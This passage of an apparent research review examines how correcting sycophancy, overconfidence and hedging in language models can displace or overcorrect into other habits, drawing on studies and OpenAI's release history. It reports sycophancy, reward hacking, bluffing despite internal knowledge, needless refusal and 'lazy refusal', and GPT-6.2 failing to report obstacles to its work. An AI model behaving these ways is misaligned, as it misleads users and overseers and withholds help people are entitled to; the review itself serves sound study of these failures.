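| Validating conduct | Commending the good intentions of someone who left rubbish in a park |

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). Of these, 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims, while 12 covered praise and 11 covered validation of the user's emotions. They also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem. The experts disagreed about whether softer behaviour, such as a gentle tone or withheld criticism, counts as sycophancy.

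Model rankings can reverse depending on which form of sycophancy is tested. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons its answer when the user disputes it, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice.

Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could strengthen or weaken a model's agreement and praise independently by changing its internal state. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which validating language mainly made people enjoy a chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer who removed only the validating language might therefore fix the problem users notice but leave in the one-sided facts that change their views.

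### What raters reward

In their classic 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to Lamparth and colleagues. A model trained on such preferences also favoured some sycophantic answers over truthful ones.

Raters do not reward every kind of sycophancy, however. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice in public preference datasets. The preferred answers more often validated the user (38% against 33%) and more often hedged instead of giving clear guidance (58% against 54%). They accepted the user's framing about as often as the rejected answers did (18% against 19%). A sample of 10,000 comparisons from another dataset showed the same pattern.

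By this evidence, accepting a flawed premise is not a rater exploit. It may be a tendency of the reference model that ratings don't discourage. If so, removing a bias from the reward would not change it, and a developer would have to reward challenges to bad premises directly.

### Training against one habit at a time

Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B against validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, with one model for each habit and another for all three. They paired answers to the same prompt, one with the habit and one without, and preferred whichever matched a person's reply. For statements with no human reply, they always preferred the answer that challenged the user's assumption.

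The first three rows of the table use posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These rows give how many percentage points more often the model showed the habit than people did. The fourth row uses statements that contain an unsupported assumption, with 50% as the baseline. The last row shows how often a model told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault.

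| Habit | Before DPO | Against validation | Against indirectness | Against framing | Against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 58 | −3 | 24 | 40 | 21 |
| Indirectness | 75 | 32 | 11 | 54 | 11 |
| Accepting the framing | 35 | 23 | 17 | 41 | 29 |
| Accepting an assumption | 32 | 11 | 29 | 35 | −15 |
| Clearing both sides | 68% | – | 75% | – | – |

Most of the side effects were improvements. Training that discouraged validating the user also made answers more direct and less accepting of their framing, as the bell-curve model predicts for habits that tend to occur together.

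Training against framing was the exception, since the model still accepted users' framing at least as often as before. Training against validation or indirectness did reduce this habit, so DPO can lower it, though Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to mitigate. The training pairs may have been the problem. People accepted the framing in 60% of their replies to general advice questions, so many pairs would have taught the model to accept it and others to challenge it.

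The last row contains the best candidate for displacement. After training against indirectness, the model cleared both sides seven points more often, a rise too large to be sampling error across 1,591 pairs of stories. A plain "not at fault" is just as direct as a plain "at fault", so training for directness does not favour the correct verdict. In longer answers, however, the same model validated both sides much less often (21%, down from 64%). The dashes mark models that failed to give a verdict on most prompts, so it is unknown whether the other corrections had the same effect. The result also comes from one trained model, and Cheng and colleagues checked answer quality with a reward model.

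Two of OpenAI's public models show a similar split. OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5. On the Reddit posts, GPT-5 was much less validating and indirect than a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery in 2025. It also cleared both sides in 22% of conflicts, down from 40%. But it accepted unsupported assumptions 95% of the time, up from 84%. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute either result to the correction, but a developer who tested only validation would have missed the increase in accepted assumptions.

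### Changing the question instead of the model

Some corrections change the model's input rather than the model itself. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes controlled experiments by Dubois and colleagues, who found that models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Writing in the first person strengthened the effect. Rephrasing a user's assertion as a neutral question should therefore reduce sycophancy.

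Cheng and colleagues also tested rewriting prompts in the third person. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o's excess validation fell from 76 points to 32, but its excess acceptance of the poster's framing rose from 34 to 41. Two Llama models changed in the same directions. On the statements with unsupported assumptions, acceptance fell in all three models. The rewriting removed the user as someone to sympathise with, but the longer Reddit posts still contained the user's version of events.

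Direct instructions were a cruder correction. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate" made the models apply the instruction to either nearly every prompt or almost none.

### When consistency training entrenches agreement

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user hints at a preferred one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added a remark favouring a wrong option, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original answer.

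The method can work without obvious side effects. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports that a later version cut sycophancy rates in three models from 10.9–18.1% to 6.7–8.6%. Accuracy rose on questions with a misleading hint and barely changed on questions without one. The tests measured agreement with wrong answers and did not cover praise or validation.

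In contrast, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training usually failed to reduce sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic. They first fine-tuned open models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. The method Irpan and colleagues had used to match a model's internal activations raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

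The two findings are compatible, because consistency training teaches the model to repeat whatever it does without the hint. That is usually an honest answer in an ordinary assistant, but in Africa and Mani's models it often already contained the fault. The starting model also mattered within their experiments. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in versions that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

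Consistency training generally reduced *reward hacking*, which here meant tricks such as writing code that passes only the known tests. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is one stable strategy, which consistency training reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms that do not persist under it. Selecting answers with an ordinary reward model also reduced reward hacking and reinforced sycophancy. Each model had been given only one fault, so these results do not show any single model trading reward hacking for sycophancy.

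Lamparth and colleagues cite a different result from the study as an early sign of displacement. The average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The direction of the change is hard to dismiss, but this before-and-after comparison pools several methods and faults, so further fine-tuning of any kind might have had the same effect.

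*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) did include a control for unspecific effects. It describes adding a sycophancy signal to a model's internal state during fine-tuning, then removing it afterwards. At modest strengths, the model learned less sycophancy than in ordinary fine-tuning. But in the largest model tested, strong random signals, used as the control, could reduce sycophancy as much or more, so a fall in a habit does not always mean that the correction acted on that habit.

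### Harsher answers without better judgment

A model can also lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing more often, whether or not the user is wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, tested for this with 4,000 Reddit posts. Other users had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not. The most effective correction, a line in the prompt asking for direct advice, even if critical, helped six of the eight models by the researchers' chosen measure.

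| Model | At-fault posters excused | Blameless posters blamed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 72% → 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 71% → 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 65% → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 57% → 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 64% → 57% |

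Across the six models, the share of at-fault posters excused fell from 48% to 26%, but the share of blameless posters blamed rose from 23% to 46%. Average accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model judged slightly better, while Llama 4 Scout mostly blamed more people. Tests on at-fault posters alone would have missed this overcorrection and shown only the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues picked the best correction by F1, which combines the share of at-fault posters a model identifies with the share of its accusations that are right. This measure favoured blame, since a model that blamed every poster would have scored 0.67, above the average of 0.61 for the uncorrected models. Gemini's reputation as the least sycophantic model has the same problem. Without any correction, it excused only 18% of at-fault posters, but it also blamed 47% of the blameless ones.

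Coldness is just as easy to mistake for honesty. ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgment of the user's feelings as validation, even when a correct and independent answer follows. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test for longer conversations, separates sycophancy from validation that fits the situation. *FIGS* also tested cold replies written to minimise ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirectness and framing. These replies passed ELEPHANT and FIGS's sycophancy measure, but most failed FIGS's measure of appropriate validation.

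Tests of pushback need a similar check, because a model that never changes its answer resists every false objection but also rejects every valid correction. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measured responses to both and found that models that did change their answers were not necessarily selective about when to do so.

Much of a measured drop in sycophancy can come from making a model more critical in general. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model's internal state, one directly against sycophancy and the other towards critical roles. Steering towards critical roles achieved 68–98% of the reduction that direct steering did. One check of whether the steered answers still stated the correct fact used eight true and eight false claims, too few to rule out a modest rise in needless disagreement.

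These results show that developers need to include cases where the user is right, but they don't establish that training against sycophancy usually makes a model contrarian. The clearest case used a prompt rather than training, and the coldest replies were written for a test.

### Warmth, length and agreement

Training can change a model's tone and agreement together, even though a model can represent them separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on warmer conversational answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the warmer models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often. The training used no preference comparisons, so a reward for agreement cannot explain the rise. Making a model friendlier could therefore bring back agreement that an earlier correction had removed, even if the reward model had been perfectly corrected.

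The warmer answers were also shorter, at 734 characters against 877. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' reanalysis of Reddit advice, in which endorsing answers were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. One plausible reason is that criticism, unlike approval, needs an explanation.

If the same difference holds between answers to one prompt, the strongest penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment would give an endorsing answer about 2.5 extra points of reward for its length alone, assuming about four characters per token.

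The reanalysis does not establish that this happens. The answers came from eight finished models, and nobody had varied the length of the answers to see whether endorsement changed. The estimate depends on what is held constant, since the gap was only 73 characters before Lamparth and colleagues adjusted for differences between posts. In two of the eight models, endorsing answers were not shorter on average. An AI judge decided which answers counted as endorsements, and its labels matched the models' own separate verdicts only 72% of the time.

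The length-penalty experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured only how often the policy gave way under pushback, not how often it endorsed the user's conduct. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy already gave way so often that there was little room for an increase. This explanation is not very convincing, because the policy still kept 42% of its correct answers without the penalty. A better test would give the penalised and unpenalised policies the same Reddit posts and count the endorsements.

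Training for shorter reasoning gives some further evidence against a general link between brevity and agreement. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured how far a user's hint shifted a model towards the suggested answer. The shift changed by less than 3 percentage points in 22 of 26 settings and shrank in the other four. Some models became easier to sway with other cues, and in one setting the influence of a cue based on frequency rose by 14.6 points. However, these models learned to shorten their reasoning, and a model can reason briefly and still include criticism in its final answer.

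## What followed corrections for overconfidence and hedging

Confident wording helps readers if a model uses it more often for right answers than for wrong ones. A rater who can't check a claim may then reasonably trust the more confident of two answers. But a model can write "The bridge opened in 1932" just as easily when the date is wrong. If ratings reward confident wording whether or not the answer is right, training makes it more common in right and wrong answers alike.

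Developers can correct a reward for length by subtracting a fixed amount per word, but no fixed deduction works for confidence, because how sure an answer should sound depends on how likely it is to be right. A penalty on every firm statement would make a model hedge even when its answer is very likely to be right.

### How raters and reward models treat a hedge

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves, though they acknowledge that their marks are not entirely free of bias. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers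 tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Other raters scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness itself, since better answers may also sound surer. In a separate analysis of quality scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. With ratings like these, a firm guess tends to score higher than an admission of ignorance.

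Reward models show the bias more directly, because researchers can change the stated confidence without changing the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to each of two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer.

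Fein and colleagues tested phrases instead of numbers, comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." for both right and wrong answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

One of the five, Skywork Llama 8B, was also the reward model in the length-penalty experiment where stated confidence rose. Its bias against hedging makes displacement a more plausible explanation for the rise. The evidence is still indirect, because Fein and colleagues tested one stock phrase on short answers to factual questions, not on answers written by the policies trained with the length penalty.

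### What an ideal reward would do

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of judging the question should rank answers in this order:

1. A right answer, stated directly
2. A right answer with a hedge
3. A wrong answer with a hedge
4. A wrong answer, stated directly

A policy has to choose its wording without knowing for certain which answers are right. Suppose it has a probability p of being right. Let G be the extra reward for stating a right answer directly instead of hedging it, and let L be the reward it loses by stating a wrong answer directly. Direct wording then earns more on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or

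p > L / (G + L)

The policy should drop the hedge once it is more than 50% sure if G and L are equal, or 75% sure if L is three times G. The ideal order of the four answers doesn't determine this threshold, so a reward model can rank them all correctly and still encourage too much hedging.

For the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, L was negative because wrong answers scored higher without the hedge. Direct wording therefore earned more reward however low the policy's confidence was. A correction that goes too far can make G negative instead, so that hedging earns more reward even at full confidence.

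### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low stated confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training calculates the reward:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

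Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true, so both are easy to apply. However, a persuasive wrong answer can still earn a bonus for confidence. The formula is also linear in s, so the reward is always highest when s is 0 or 1. With a penalty equal to the squared difference between s and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), a policy that is 70% sure would do best by stating 70%.

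The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six test sets, with the model answering directly instead of reasoning first. As before, a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, no correction | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
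| Corrected reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| Corrected reward formula | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because that policy also had to state its confidence during training. Both corrections lowered calibration error relative to that policy without reducing accuracy. But discrimination only returned to about its pre-RLHF level, which is barely better than chance. The corrected policies expressed less confidence overall, but readers could still learn little from it about which answers to trust.

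They also remained very overconfident on hard questions. On school mathematics problems, the ordinary PPO policy was right 11% of the time, and its calibration error implies an average stated confidence of about 99%. With the corrected formula, the policy was right 10% of the time and about 91% confident.

These results show no sign of blanket hedging. Scores on two general chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, also stayed close to ordinary PPO's. But a single quality score can't show whether everyday answers became vaguer, and a policy might learn to state lower confidence scores without changing its prose.

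Fein and colleagues found clearer signs of overcorrection inside the reward model. They applied reward shaping, the method they had used for length, at three strengths to stated confidence. They measured the rank correlation between the confidence label (low, medium or high) that the model scored highest on a right answer and whether it had ranked that answer first. A higher correlation means better calibration.

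| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Allen Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

At full strength, the correction roughly doubled the correlation for both Skywork Qwen models and more than halved it for the two Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models started with the best calibration, so their preference for confidence contained more information for the correction to remove. At half strength, the correction harmed none of the four, but a developer who tuned it on one reward model could easily damage another.

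A related correction, for hedging phrases, left average accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark unchanged at 70.1%. But when the corrected and uncorrected reward models disagreed about which answer was best, an AI judge rated the corrected model's choice as more uncertain. Training a policy against the corrected reward might make it hedge more in general, but Fein and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

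### Bluffing and false ignorance

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human ratings raised people's approval of a model's answers without a matching rise in correctness.

Later work suggests that a model can learn to bluff while still representing the right answer internally. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from a set of rules. The training rewarded an unproved "yes", even when the right answer was "no". When the reward for bluffing was high enough, the model almost entirely stopped giving the honest "no". But in all ten of the models they examined after this collapse, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before training could still distinguish puzzles whose right answer was "yes" from those whose right answer was "no". Correcting this kind of overconfidence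 requires changing what is rewarded, because more knowledge would not remove the incentive to bluff.

One way to correct overconfidence is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. A common version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right, p, is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 9, if it is more than 90% sure.

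Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70% of its attempted problems right. At that accuracy, answering an average problem breaks even at a penalty of λ = 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of new problems. A model that judged each problem separately would still have answered those it could solve more than 90% of the time, and with problems this easy there were presumably many. Training seems to have taught the model to decline problems in general.

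The researchers saw a similar overshoot when they trained two models to check Python programs. A model could call a program correct and receive a fixed reward without any check, or call it buggy and receive a larger reward if it supplied an input that exposed the bug. When the average reward for reporting a bug was initially twice the reward for saying "correct", the models still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about the same as before training. When it was initially three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

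At the higher reward, the models also correctly flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, so the training would have looked successful in a test on buggy programs alone. Bottman and Oblomkov explain the false bug reports by showing that an update on one program also shifts the verdict on others. There was only one run per model at each reward level, but the level at which the problem began matched a prediction from measurements made before training.

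Instructions can also overcorrect. When Hosking and colleagues told models to answer cautiously, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. One model gave a recipe for sloe gin by default, but under the cautious instruction it said it didn't know much about making it. The instruction had told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, so the model was partly doing as it was told. Even so, asking for a humbler tone can lead a model to withhold an answer it could have given.

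These failures are overcorrection, and differ from most side effects of correcting length or flattery. Raters dislike refusals, so false ignorance isn't a rater exploit in these cases. It spreads because the developer rewards it directly. Lowering that reward should therefore help, although models that have collapsed completely may not recover, because they no longer produce enough real attempts at answering for training to reward.

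Some developers adjust the reward for declining to answer as training proceeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for search agents, models that look things up in several steps. These models can drift into "lazy refusal" because declining takes less work. The reward for declining is higher on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. It also falls if the model declines more often than expected and rises if it declines too rarely.

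Even simpler rewards don't always cause overshoot. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and say what information was missing. The model improved on those questions and still performed strongly on answerable ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. These successes rely on questions whose answers a program or answer key can check. Most requests for advice or explanation can't be checked this way, so developers have to use raters or AI judges, whose bias towards confidence then returns.

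### The Kimi K2 rubric

A correction for one habit can also be designed to reward confidence. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the rubric that the Chinese lab Moonshot had a model use to grade answers during training. The rubric bars answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they are good. It also asks for one well-defined answer when the user expects a choice.

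The report warns that this framework "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions. It attributes this to the preference for decisive answers and a ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The two printed rules don't mention hedging, so the grader may have applied the rule against self-justification more broadly, or Moonshot may have given the grader fuller instructions than the report prints.

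Bai and colleagues present the tilt toward confidence as a possible side effect but do not measure it. If it did occur, it would be weak evidence for displacement. A grader that penalizes hedges rewards confidence whether or not it also penalizes flattery, so the extra confidence could come directly from the hedging rule. Matched runs with and without that rule, both keeping the ban on praise, would separate the rule's effect from displacement.

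### How often leading models guess

Models from different developers vary widely in how often they guess on public tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. Among models released in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

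A low rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. Another answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63, for a rate of 10%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Declining everything can't explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement, since its accuracy also rose modestly.

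The figures can't show why the models differ. Anthropic may have rewarded abstention more, used different training data or given its models different instructions, and the models also differ in what they know. The cause of the fall at OpenAI is also unclear, because the company changed models and not just the reward. The rates also don't measure wording, so a model that seldom guesses on this test might still sound too sure when it gives advice, or hedge unnecessarily.

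## The sequence of habits in successive public models

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of ChatGPT's habits in dated release notes, launch announcements and two investigations of its own mistakes. Most entries record a complaint and a change but no test of what caused the complaint, so they don't establish that each exploit replaced the last, although they seem to show this when read in order.

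### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two opposite changes in early 2025 to the emoji use of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In January the model became "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", and in March an update reduced emoji and nested formatting. On April 25 OpenAI finished releasing another update, which the notes describe as making the model more proactive. Users found that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

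OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The dates alone would have suggested that flattery replaced emoji.

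A new reward with enough weight can make training favor flattery even if no other habit was corrected. Suppose the main reward gives flattery −1 and the thumbs reward gives it +1. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, flattery scores −0.8, and at 60% it scores +0.2. The April episode was therefore probably the result of a new incentive rather than displacement. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no results from a run without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

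Before release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of ordinary users also liked the model, but that trial was a poor check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward.

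OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating personality problems as a reason to delay a release.

### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

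OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The model was released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If the test grader resembled the training grader, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy that grader.

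An outside comparison found a similar fall in sycophancy. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 people hold 850 blind conversations with both models, mostly about personal matters. They reported some sycophancy in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5, but preferred GPT-4o by 48% to 43%, with the rest tied. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but the margin of error on the gap is about six points with this many conversations. The evaluators more often found GPT-5 stiff, although they marked over half of both models' answers as robotic.

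Coldness made people like the answers less, so it is not a rater exploit, and the change from flattery to coldness can't be displacement in this report's sense. It may be overcorrection, if the sycophancy reward also discouraged warmth that users valued. But GPT-5 was also a new model, and any of its many other differences could have made it more formal.

OpenAI soon added some warmth back. *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, from Tom's Guide, quotes a company post that promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. One user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" was appearing where it had not before. OpenAI had added this mild praise on purpose, so its return does not show that training had produced a new form of flattery.

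### Warmer models and the corrections of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced in November that the new model was "warmer by default". One sample answer to a request for relaxation tips begins "I've got you, Ron". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had grown attached to ChatGPT's personality and had protested when it changed. This time, some users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar.

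Users probably complained about GPT-5.1's tone because OpenAI set out to make the model warmer and they disliked how it did so. Experiments suggest that making a model warmer can also make it agree more with false beliefs, but complaints about tone cannot show whether that happened in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT's tone and style at least six times in just over four months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change OpenAI described |
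|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless refusals, caveats and reassurances |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less length, formatting and emoji, and fewer follow-up questions |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

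The reassurances that OpenAI corrected on March 3 predate GPT-5.2, the model it blamed for them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) criticises GPT-5.2 for telling someone who asked about dating "you're not broken", and promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Entrepreneur reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions over this therapy-like tone. But when OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 the previous November, it used an answer ending "Take a breath. You're good." to illustrate a more empathetic tone.

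The source of the habit is unknown. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. That training could have led later models to treat ordinary questions as signs of distress. This is a reasonable guess, but the order of events is the only public evidence for it.

Several other corrections targeted familiar habits. OpenAI had already reduced emoji in March 2025, but GPT-5.3's sample poem about a retiring postman still ended with a mailbox emoji. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised fewer "gratuitous emojis" and less excess formatting. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model*, the new model used about 30% fewer words than its predecessor. Three weeks later, OpenAI was still correcting it for long answers and bullet points.

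In November, after the release of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. This habit is much odder, and its cause is the best documented in the record.

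Complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar had prompted OpenAI to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

The words became more common still with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time the investigators found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to use language playfully and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses had on average about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

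The instructions alone did not explain why the habit kept growing. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that mentioned neither. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these creatures higher.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them, because training had reinforced a general tendency to use them.

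Reused training data gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so a model trained on them would mention goblins more often, and its answers could then enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

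OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder reproduced the instruction.

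The same goblin habit returned in GPT-5.5, and no new exploit had replaced it. OpenAI had corrected the product and its future training, but GPT-5.5 had already learned from the old examples. Exploits can therefore come back when a correction misses data produced before it. Raccoons and pigeons appeared in the same data as the goblins, and nothing indicates that they increased once goblins declined, so they are not evidence that a new habit replaced the old one.

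The evidence for the cause is strong for a release history, but OpenAI does not describe a matched training run without the Nerdy reward. Another reward could have favoured creatures both with and without the instructions, which would also make the two rates rise together. The concentration of creatures in Nerdy responses and the scores on matched answers make the company's explanation more likely.

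### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

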